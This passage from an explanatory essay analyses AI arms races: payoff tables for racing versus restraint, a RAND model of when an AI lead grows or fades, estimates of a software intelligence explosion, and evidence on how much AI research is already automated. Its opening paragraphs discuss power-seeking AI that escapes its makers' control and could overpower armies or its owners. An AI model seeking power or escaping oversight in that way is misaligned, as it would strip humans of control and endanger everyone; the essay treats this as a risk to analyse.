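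Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Katzke and Futerman don't give a probability, but argue that the danger is greatest in exactly the circumstances that would make racing worthwhile. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of its owner. It would probably have to improve very fast to gain such an advantage, because with slower progress rivals would keep up or intervene. Such fast improvement would leave its makers little time to check it.

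Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a race weakens safety research. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more dangerous one arrives. Much safety research also consists of looking for signs of danger, which is of little use to a company that won't stop when it finds them because it fears falling behind.

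Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that those models can do safety research themselves. They have a point. If AI makes all research ten times faster, safety researchers might get as much done in five weeks as they now do in a year. But this assumes that companies still give safety the same share of their computing power, which is the first thing a close race puts at risk. Faster research also doesn't help with work that has to go at human speed, such as debating laws or building trust between hostile governments.

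Even if the AI obeyed its owners perfectly, most people in the winning country might lose out. American supporters of racing usually say they want to protect democracy from a Chinese superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman respond that a system that could overpower China could also overpower Congress and the courts. The few people who controlled it, perhaps the head of a company or part of the security services, could carry out a coup much more easily. A rushed, secret project would leave little chance to put limits on them. Some people would still prefer an unaccountable group of Americans to the Chinese Communist Party, but rule by such a group would not be democracy.

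All these arguments are aimed at people who believe in a decisive advantage. Someone who thinks leads fade has less reason to race, and less reason to fear a preventive war, because a rival that can catch up later needn't attack now. The risk of losing control still matters if leads fade, since a dangerous AI could do great harm without being able to conquer a superpower.

### If the rival races anyway

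The racers' main reply is that restraint is dangerous unless the other side shows it too. In TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, David Sacks, then at the White House, is quoted as saying that if Americans "hobble ourselves with unnecessary regulations", China will take advantage and win. Aschenbrenner worries more about the dangers than Sacks does, and asks in *The Free World Must Prevail* whether humanity will destroy itself along the way, but he still concludes that the United States has to stay ahead.

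Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a sensible government could reach that conclusion. Suppose American officials believe that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. They also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they would consider as bad as losing control. On those figures they should go ahead, even though this means accepting a 10% risk of human extinction.

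But the 20% depends partly on what the United States does, because an American race gives China a reason to start its own. If an agreement with inspections could bring that figure down to 5%, the same officials should hold back. The 10% would probably rise if they had to hurry.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the disagreement as a series of payoffs for one country, which depend on what it and its rival do. They begin with the racers' assumptions and change one thing at a time:

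| Assumptions | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than racers think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not gain a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race even though they would both prefer that neither did. In the last row, a country does best by making the same choice as its rival. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Neither side wants to cheat on an agreement that the other is keeping, so both will hold back if each is confident enough that the other will.

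How sure a country must be that its rival will hold back depends on the payoffs. With the numbers in the last row, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. In their illustration, Katzke and Futerman value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a mutual race at 1 and holding back alone at 0, so a chance of just over 11% is enough. But if holding back alone means being permanently dominated, and its value in the last row drops from 0 to −10, the country has to be about 85% sure of its rival. The belief that the winner takes all therefore makes an agreement more valuable but harder to rely on.

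(Both pairs of authors chose their numbers to show which outcomes are better than others, and not by how much. The calculation therefore can't tell a government what to do, but it does show what the two sides are really arguing about.)

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it unrealistic for a country to be certain that its rival will race no matter what, and they don't say what it should do in that case. In 2025 they didn't think an all-out race had started, because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI and researchers still moved freely between countries. Rendall and colleagues were still unconvinced in October 2026 that China was racing to superintelligence. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium. Leonard Dung worked on all three papers, so they aren't three independent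 opinions.

Supporters of racing often hold their case to too low a standard. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, they have to show that the United States would end up better off racing than following some other strategy, even after China reacts, and not just that winning would be better than losing. People who favour restraint have to meet the same standard, and for them the difficult part is verification.

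Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying a ban on superintelligence. Countries often reject arms control because inspectors checking compliance might discover other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a ban would largely avoid this problem, because a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. The claim about satellites still looks right, at least until developers can manage with less hardware, but the claim about civilian AI looks doubtful now that the companies closest to superintelligence are selling their models to the public. A data centre that answers customers' questions during the day could run automated AI research at night, and it would look the same from above. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing, which is one of the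 things companies and governments most want to keep secret.

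## A model of when a lead grows and when it fades

The four views recognise the same forces but disagree mostly about how strong they are. A lead can reinforce itself through research, experience and investment, while rivals can reduce it by copying the leader and by investing too. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) combines these forces in one set of equations and works out when a lead grows and when it fades.

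Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a state in which economic feedback keeps widening the gap between leader and follower, so that the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter without some large outside shock. The name echoes Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", but Sytsma makes no claim about conquest and doesn't require the leader to cross any threshold of capability. Even a small lead can become decisive if it grows by itself, because the definition depends on the direction in which the gap is moving rather than its size.

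### How the model measures a lead

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or a group of countries. It tracks the gaps between them in technology (how productive their AI and other methods are), deployment (how much AI labour their economies use), hardware (the chips and data centres that run the AI) and capital (all their other machines and buildings).

Suppose AI workers can replace human ones completely, and each does as much as a person. The leader runs three AI workers per inhabitant, and the follower runs one. With people included, the leader has four workers per inhabitant and the follower has two, so the leader's workforce is in effect twice as large.

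Sytsma measures every gap as the natural logarithm of a ratio, so equality is 0, a twofold lead is about 0.69, and a 100-fold lead is about 4.6. On this scale, if the leader starts out four times as productive as the follower, halving the gap leaves it twice as productive, and doubling the gap makes it sixteen times as productive.

The gaps combine into a gap in income per person:

income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

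For example, a leader with technology twice as good and a workforce twice as large, but no extra capital, has about 2.6 times the follower's income. Once it has built the machines and buildings that its higher productivity justifies, it has four times the follower's income. Sytsma runs the model with "fast" capital, which adjusts at once, and with "slow" capital, which builds up over years.

At the start, the leader gets an extra push in technology, deployment and hardware, for reasons outside the model. After 3, 6, 12 or 24 months the push fades away, and from then on the gaps depend only on one another. If there is plenty of hardware, two equations settle what happens:

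yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

- λx (lambda-x) is what the technology gap does when left to itself. It is negative if rivals copy and catch up. It is positive if better AI helps the leader to build still better AI faster than rivals can copy it, and Sytsma counts any run with a positive λx as an intelligence explosion.
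- λz is the same thing for deployment. Sytsma always makes it negative, because the leader eventually runs out of new uses for AI while the follower imitates the old ones.
- β (beta) is learning by doing, or how much the leader's technology improves because it uses more AI.
- ρ (rho) is how much better technology leads to wider use.

The lead fades only if both of these conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0

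λx × λz > β × ρ

Under the first condition, a gap that widens by itself cannot outweigh one that fades. The second condition can be derived from a technology gap of 1, ignoring the minus signs. That gap raises the deployment gap until fading offsets the increase, at a deployment gap of ρ/λz. Experience from the extra deployment then adds β × ρ/λz a year to the technology gap, while copying removes λx. The lead shrinks if copying removes more than experience adds, and multiplying both amounts by λz gives the second condition.

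### One lead that fades and one that grows

Sytsma illustrates the model with several scenarios. In "scaling wall", AI progress stalls and the leader learns little from experience with AI. Both λx and λz are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of λx and λz is 0.0625, well above the product of β and ρ, 0.005, so the lead fades.

When the two λs are equal, the gap's long-run growth rate is λ plus the square root of β × ρ. Here that is −0.25 + 0.07, or about −0.18 a year, so the gap halves about every 3.9 years. A leader that starts 10% ahead in both technology and deployment is about 5% ahead after four years and less than 2% ahead after ten.

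In the "development flywheel", rivals copy almost as quickly, with both λs at −0.2, but β and ρ are each 0.9. The product of the λs is now 0.04, while the product of β and ρ is 0.81. The gap grows at a rate of −0.2 + 0.9, or 0.7 a year, so it doubles about once a year. The same 10% lead becomes 21% after one year and 47% after two. After four years, the leader's technology is nearly five times as good as the follower's. Income depends on both gaps, so if nothing interfered, the leader would be 100 times richer in about four and a half years.

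That future requires extraordinary gains from experience, but not an intelligence explosion. With β at 0.9, a leader whose AI-boosted workforce was 2.7 times as large as its rival's would multiply its lead in technology by about 2.5 in a year, just from what it learned by using AI.

### Why scarce hardware can work both ways

A flywheel this fast soon runs short of chips. Whenever the leader's gap in deployment exceeds its gap in hardware, the model pulls the deployment gap back, at a speed set by τ (tau). The leader also learns only from AI that it is actually running. Growth then depends on how quickly it can add hardware:

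yearly change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

Here μ (mu) is how strongly a lead in income speeds up the growth of the lead in hardware, and λh is how the hardware gap changes when left to itself, which is always downwards in Sytsma's ranges. If technology and hardware both tend to fade, and capital is fast, the lead grows when:

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

For the flywheel, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2. The left side is then 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead still grows. But scarce hardware slows that growth, and the gap now takes about four and a half years to double instead of one.

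Later, the same scarcity of hardware protects the leader, because a follower that has copied the leader's best model has less income to spend on chips to run it. Sytsma calculates that once the leader's income is 100 times the follower's, a leader with a μ of 0.1 spends as much on hardware in a year as the follower's whole economy produces in ten. The slowdown gives the follower time to catch up, but if the follower doesn't use that time, it eventually can't afford the hardware it needs.

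This is the cycle of income and chips that people like Anthropic's policy staff expect, but it requires the leader to reinvest enough. With the flywheel's other parameters fixed, the lead grows only when μ is above roughly 0.036. Sytsma treats μ as corresponding to the share of national income invested in AI infrastructure, from 0.3% in ordinary times to 10% in something like a wartime mobilisation, so the tipping point would be about 3.6% of national income.

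The United States may not be far below that. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, puts American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and the shells of data centres at 2.5% of the country's output in the third quarter of 2026, about double its average before the boom. With μ at 0.025, the flywheel's lead would fade, but with a half-life of nearly 20 years. The comparison is loose because Klein's figure includes equipment unrelated to AI and measures total spending rather than the effect of being richer than a rival.

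### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, each run covering 20 years. Half the runs had fast capital and half had slow capital.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The lead fades | about 840 | 21% |
| The lead grows, but the income gap is below 100-fold at year 20 | about 1,130 | 28% |
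| The income gap reaches 100-fold, with an intelligence explosion | 1,942 | 49% |
| The income gap reaches 100-fold, without an intelligence explosion | 82 | 2% |

To open a 100-fold gap from a level start, the leading bloc would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. Just over half the runs (2,024) reached that gap, and 96% of those included an intelligence explosion. Of the 82 that did not, 80 relied on reinvestment in hardware and two on the flywheel alone, since a flywheel usually hits the limits of its hardware before the gap grows that large. In an essay also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs with an explosion took three years.

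The length of the head start made little difference to whether a lead grew. About a fifth of leads faded whether the initial push lasted three months or two years. A longer push did make the growing leads bigger. With fast capital, 46% of runs reached a 100-fold gap after a three-month push and 62% after a two-year one. If the model is right, whether the United States is three months or a year ahead of China has little effect on whether its lead would grow.

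Sytsma classes the runs in the table's second row as decisive economic advantages because their equations are unstable, but reports an average income ratio of only about 1.3 at year 20. Many rich countries differ in income by 30% today, and we don't consider the poorer ones defeated. (The 1.3 is probably a median, because about 40 of these runs ended with ratios between 50 and 100, enough to lift the mean above 2.5 even if all the others had ended with equal incomes.) The model therefore doesn't show that four leads in five become overwhelming.

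### Could the follower still stop it?

Sytsma took the runs that reached a 100-fold gap and reran them from the point where the leader first had five times the follower's income, this time letting the follower respond. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts the leader's hardware supply. The medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, tightens the hardware bottleneck by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02.

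This prevented the 100-fold gap in 67.5% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6.2% of those with one. A version 50% stronger prevented it in 92.8% and 11.5% of runs, respectively. A milder policy, "ecosystem containment", is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. At medium strength, it prevented the gap in 14.5% of the runs without an explosion and 0.6% of the runs with one.

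The policy does poorly against explosions partly because it is small. λx can be as high as 0.50, so subtracting 0.04 leaves most explosions nearly as strong as before. Sytsma has shown that a small reduction in λx doesn't stop a strong explosion, but hasn't shown that no policy could.

In this scenario, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips, the reverse of American export controls. It's unclear how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could do this. China's hold on rare earths gives it some power of this kind, but the model doesn't cover whether a follower would have enough.

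There is also a problem with the definition of a decisive economic advantage, which is supposed to be one that the follower's own policies can't undo. If denial prevents the 100-fold gap in two-thirds of the cases without an explosion, many of the leads that the model had already classed as decisive in those cases may not have been decisive when the follower acted.

Sytsma concludes in *Decisive Economic Advantage* that early, weak action works better than late, strong action. This fits the runs with an explosion better than those without one. Strong denial averts about a quarter of the explosion-driven gaps if it starts early, but only 11.5% if it starts at a fivefold gap. Without an explosion, strong denial succeeds 93% of the time even when it starts late, compared with 30% for weak denial, and starting strong denial earlier makes little difference.

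### How much the chosen ranges decide

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it should be positive in 62.5% of the runs, which means the technology gap widens by itself. The lead can't fade in those runs. λz is always negative, so a positive λx makes their product negative, while β × ρ is never below zero, and the second condition for fading fails whatever the other values are. A hardware shortage doesn't change this. Sytsma's assumptions therefore guaranteed that about 2,500 of the 4,000 leads would grow.

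Roughly 78% of the runs with an explosion reached a 100-fold gap, but only about 5% of the runs without one did. With all the other ranges unchanged, someone who gave an explosion a 50% chance would get a 100-fold gap about 42% of the time, and someone who gave it a 10% chance would get one about 13% of the time. On these figures, most of the disagreement about a 100-fold gap comes from disagreement about λx.

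The top of its range comes from a short calculation. AI software has recently been improving as if the available compute doubled every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated AI research would make this four times as fast, adding three times 1.4. Half of the improvement counts towards the economy's technology in general, and a quarter of the leader's speed-up stays with the leader because rivals never manage to copy it:

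1.4 × 3 × ½ × ¼ ≈ 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.50. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If a tenth stayed, the top of the range would be 0.21, and about 41% of the draws would be explosions. If half stayed, the top would be 1.05, and 78% of the draws would be explosions. The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated AI research. A follower that automated its research six months later would get its own speed-up, but the simulations don't include a date for this.

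The calculation doesn't quite match the equation it's used in, either. It gives the amount by which the gap grows each year, whereas λx is the yearly growth per unit of existing gap. If a technology gap of 0.1, a lead of about 10%, grew by 0.5 every year, it would reach 5.1 after ten years, a ratio of about 160. With λx at 0.5 and no contribution from deployment, the gap would grow by less than 0.07 in the first year but reach nearly 15 after ten, a ratio of almost three million. So the equation understates what the calculation implies when the lead is small and vastly overstates it when the lead is large. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up got easier as the gap grew, the gap would level off at a very large but finite size instead of widening forever.

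The other ranges also favour growth. Sytsma drew β and ρ from 0 to 1 because, as the report acknowledges, there is no evidence on how strong these effects would be. Their average product is 0.25, while the fastest fading in the ranges, a λx of −0.30 with a λz of −0.36, gives a product of only 0.108. When hardware is plentiful, average learning effects therefore outweigh even the fastest copying in the model. Many leads still faded, mainly because hardware was limited.

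Other economists have assumed much faster copying. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower to find out how long an agreement to pause AI development could last. The model assumes that copying closes about 10.6% of the gap in capability each month, or roughly −1.3 as a yearly rate. Copying alone would then halve the gap in six and a half months, compared with 2.3 years at Sytsma's fastest rate. If Sytsma's range for λx had run from −1.3 to 0.50, only 28% of the draws would have been explosions.

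Gan's rate is also an assumption, chosen to fit a scenario in which the leader stops and a follower six months behind catches up within a year. Gan measures the gap on an index of capability instead of as a logarithm, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. But a rate that one careful modeller finds reasonable is far outside the range that another considers wide, and only evidence on how fast companies copy one another can settle which is closer.

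For all these reasons, the shares in the table aren't probabilities. This sort of exercise is usually called *exploratory modelling*, which an older RAND paper, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), distinguishes from using a model to predict. It can show which assumptions lead to which outcomes, but the number of runs that reach an outcome depends on how many the modeller started with assumptions that favour it. Sytsma's report is careful about this. The essay is less careful when it states that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions" on the grounds that 40% to 60% of the simulations reached a 100-fold gap. An assumption from the middle of a range is unexceptional only if the range is realistic, and the most important range here runs from a known rate of obsolescence to a conjecture.

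The conditions themselves are more reliable, because they don't depend on how anyone chooses the numbers. Given these conditions, people who expect leads to fade have to argue that copying outpaces both learning and reinvestment, not just that copying happens. People who expect a lead to last have to show that rivals can't match some part of the leader's advantage before it has funded the next one.

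### What the model leaves out

If we assume that AI can replace human labour completely, a lead in AI easily becomes a lead in income. But Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that production is limited by its weakest links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Growth doesn't speed up much until AI can do nearly all such tasks. A leader could therefore have several times as many AI workers as its rival and still not be much richer, because both would be waiting for people to make these decisions.

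Sytsma considers a version in which people remain partly necessary. The feedback through deployment is then proportional to AI's share of the effective workforce, so if AI did half the work, the feedback would be roughly half as strong. That could save a follower in a close case, but not in the flywheel case, where β × ρ would still be about ten times the level needed for the lead to grow. Human bottlenecks make a decisive economic advantage slower and less likely in this model, but they don't rule it out.

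The model also assumes that AI works reliably and stays under its owner's control. That assumption is most doubtful in the runs with an intelligence explosion. Some of the 1,942 runs that end with a leader 100 times richer might in reality end with no human leader.

Finally, the model has only two blocs, and their membership is fixed. Other countries can't ally with the follower, pool their chips with it, or play the two powers off against each other. The blocs barely trade, so the follower can't get richer by buying the leader's AI services, as most of the world now does. The follower can't overtake through a breakthrough, and no government goes to war at a fivefold gap to avoid facing a tenfold one. Most of these omissions favour the leader. Leaving out trade could favour either side, since selling AI abroad would also earn the leader money for its next data centre.

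## Whether automated AI research favours the leader or the follower

Sytsma's results depend mostly on whether automated research makes a lead widen by itself. Suppose the follower is six months behind, and AI research runs four times faster once a company's models reach a certain capability. In the six months before the follower also reaches it, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old speed. After that, both work at the new speed.

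The follower is still six months behind, because it reaches every level six months after the leader did. But automation has quadrupled the difference in what their systems can do, from six months of progress at the old pace to two years.

If the speed keeps rising, the gap in capability keeps growing. Say the speed doubles with every further two years' worth of progress. The leader then covers the first two years' worth in six months, the next in three months and the next in six weeks. Nine months after its research took off, it is three years' worth ahead of the follower, and six weeks later it is four and a half years' worth ahead. The lead in time is still six months. (On paper, this leader makes infinite progress within a year, so something has to slow it down.)

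The lead in time grows only if the follower speeds up less than the leader did. If the follower has fewer chips and its research merely doubles in speed, it needs a year to cover what the leader covered in six months, so a six-month lead grows to a year.

Copying helps the follower. Suppose the follower can always reproduce what the leader had three months earlier. That halves the lead in time, but with research running at four times the old speed, three months now brings as much progress as a year did before, which is twice the original gap. To restore the original capability gap, the follower would have to copy everything within six weeks. Copying therefore has to speed up as much as research does to keep the gap from growing, and that is hard if the follower must wait for the leader to release something.

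### When each improvement pays for the next

Whether research keeps getting faster depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, who improve the software further. But the easy improvements are made first, so each new one takes more work. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) expresses the balance as r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research doubles.

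Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so:

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer. Progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion, and slows down whenever r is below 1, which they call a fizzle. (Sytsma used "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for any technology gap that widens by itself.)

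We can apply this to two companies with equal numbers of chips, one of which automates its research six months before the other. Suppose the first doubling takes each of them a month. If r is 3, the leader's doublings would shorten so quickly that they would all fit into less than three months. Its software would reach its physical limit before the follower had automated its own research.

With r at 0.7, the leader's software is about 14 times as efficient as the follower's when the follower automates. Six months later it is 3.3 times as efficient, and a year after that 1.8 times. Before automation, with efficiency doubling about every six months as it does now, a six-month lead made the leader's software about twice as efficient. In a fizzle, the leader therefore gets a large advantage for a few months and then returns to roughly the lead it had before.

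An explosion would also eventually reach a limit, and a follower could catch up while the leader was stuck there. Davidson and Houlden treat the distance to that limit as a separate quantity in a follow-up model. If the limit is close, even a true explosion might not take the leader far enough ahead to matter.

Eth and Davidson base their estimate of r on measurements by the research group Epoch AI. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8, for chess programs, to 3.5, for programs that solve logic puzzles. They raise their best guess to between 1 and 4 because these figures miss new abilities and improvements that developers make after the main training run. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made all this progress while their supply of chips was growing, and in an explosion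 in software alone it would not be. They put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all the research and nobody stops it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that in models like Eth and Davidson's, enough first-year computer science students could replace the best researcher at OpenAI. Tadepalli's newer model splits the condition in two. AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task, and it has to get more done per chip. If AI becomes more efficient but still can't do some of the tasks, research has to wait for people to do them. A fixed number of chips has to be divided among more and more tasks if AI can do all of them but doesn't become more efficient.

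Progress in capability and progress in efficiency each have their own r, and the outcome depends on the smaller one. Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion follows in 49% of the simulations. The outcome is this uncertain mainly because nobody knows how fast efficiency is improving. Explosions occur in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

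### Whether research would run out of chips

Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out the ones they need for experiments. This could matter a lot. If a company had a million AI researchers but only enough chips for ten experiments, most of the researchers would have little to do.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. They examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute as wages and compute prices changed between 2014 and 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and an intelligence explosion is possible. If it is below 1, the shortage limits progress however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require discoveries to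 get easier as technology improves, in which case human researchers could have started one without AI.

Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers from the same 27 data points. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies had bought far more of it per employee, as one would expect if the two could substitute for each other.

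For experiments close to the size of a company's biggest AI models, the estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. Chips got cheaper, but the models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to a researcher's salary. The companies kept paying for them, which suggests that extra researchers could not take their place. The economic model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution at all.

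The two versions differ on whether small experiments can teach researchers what they need to know about large models. Eth and Davidson think they often can. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. Eth and Davidson also point out that better software reduces the compute needed for every experiment. But if the experiments have to be close to the frontier, that doesn't help, because the same improvements push the frontier up just as fast.

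The data aren't good enough to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each company, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. When they counted frontier experiments, this meant assuming that the number a company could run never changed, and they warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

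Training also takes time. Eth and Davidson consider a company whose first fully automated training run takes two months. If each run took 75% as long as the last, the company could complete any number of runs within eight months. At 90%, it would need 20 months. In both cases, a follower six months behind would automate its own research before the leader had finished, so even a modest delay from training could prevent the leader from finishing before anyone else starts.

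A shortage of chips would slow both sides, but it would slow the side with fewer chips more. Anthropic expects that once AI can build its own successors, the pace will be "determined entirely by the availability of compute" (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The compute bottleneck is therefore a good objection to Aschenbrenner's hope that a few months' lead could be decisive, but not to Parrack's argument that the United States will stay ahead for as long as it has many more chips than China.

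### How much research AI already does

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models rated who had led it. The figure measures how the work was divided, not how much faster it went. If the work Claude led had previously taken 26% of the researchers' time and now took none, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

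The true effect could be smaller, because some of the work would not have been done without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April. The supervising engineer thought they would have taken a person four years, and probably nobody would have made them without Claude. The effect could also be bigger, if handing over routine work lets the best researchers concentrate on the problems that were slowing everyone down.

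In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. These averages don't show whether the failures delay the rest of the research, and they cover only the tasks that people chose to give the agents. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that AI is progressing more slowly in real work than on benchmarks. From June to October, the length of task that agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than popular forecasts implied.

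Benchmarks can mislead because their starting points differ so much. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model must speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, set a similar task but started with code that volunteers had been improving for almost two years. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best two of six models gained about 1% and 1.5%, on budgets of up to $10,000 a run. Stronger models have come out since, but the contrast still matters for the race because a leading company's code is much more like METR's starting point. METR (2026) warns that agents may do well on textbook problems but be unable to improve algorithms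 that experts have already refined.

Estimates of the overall speed-up have risen during the year. In August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later investigated the company with access to internal information. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

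Outsiders had trouble seeing this acceleration. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. Epoch can test only the models that companies make available, and the acceleration is much clearer when METR includes Anthropic's internal models. A follower that judges its position by released models may be further behind than it thinks.

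The most striking figure comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict text they haven't seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models have scored below 0.8. METR calculated in November 2026 that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early that year than from 2022 through 2025.

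Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI credits the steeper fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, so the fall doesn't show that AI made research seven times faster. The earlier period was also unusually slow. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI was getting most of its gains from later stages of training. The record covers only OpenAI, so it can't show whether the company is pulling away from its followers or their losses are falling just as fast.

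Cunningham and colleagues connect figures like these to the condition for an explosion using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that progress would sustain itself if every extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. In early 2025, the benefit to Anthropic's researchers was close to zero. By the spring of 2026, after the index had risen roughly 16 points, they said that Claude made them about four times as productive. That comes to about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, because people overestimate how much AI helps them.

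They also expect the figure to rise, and METR's later findings suggest that it has. But a doubling in speed isn't enough to show that the threshold has been crossed, because companies were also adding people and chips. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. A simple model published in METR's *Notes* in February 2026 projected 99% automation in around 2032.

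### Using the leader's model to overtake it

Amodei wrote in 2025 that, because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Whitfill and Wu quote the line as typical of the industry. But the argument assumes that only the leader can use its AI researchers, whereas AI companies sell access to their models.

Suppose the leader uses each model it builds to help build the next, and puts its third model on the market. A follower can rent that model and use it to build a fourth. If the follower finishes first, it takes the lead without having paid for the research behind the first two. On this argument, automated research should make catching up easier than it was when the best researchers were people, because a follower couldn't hire a rival's entire research staff.

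It follows from this argument that a follower can match the quality of the leader's researchers, but not that it will overtake the leader. The leader has the third model too, and a head start on the fourth. It probably also has more chips and knows more about how it built the earlier models. A follower that rents a model doesn't get its weights, so it still has to train its own system on its own hardware. If both sides use the same AI researchers, the one with more compute will probably win.

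The follower would also be paying its rival. If it had 1,000 researchers who each rented $2,400 worth of AI a day, as much as the median OpenAI researcher uses, it would spend about $600 million over 250 working days. The leader could spend its share of that money on chips.

A leader could try to stop its model from helping competitors. It could forbid this in its terms of service, limit how much any customer can use, or hide the model's reasoning, as OpenAI has done. None of these is easy to enforce against a follower that buys through other companies, and a request to fix some training code looks much the same whether it comes from a rival or a university. (The follower might instead distil the model or steal its weights, and stolen weights would give it the researchers without the bill.)

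The more reliable method is to withhold the model. A company could use its best system for its own research and sell a weaker one, or one that is very good at something narrow, such as law or drug design, but poor at building AI. The follower could then rent only systems that are worse at AI research than the leader's own. If the company keeps each new model to itself for six months while its research runs at four times the old speed, it makes two years' worth of progress before the follower can rent that model.

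### What it costs to hold a model back

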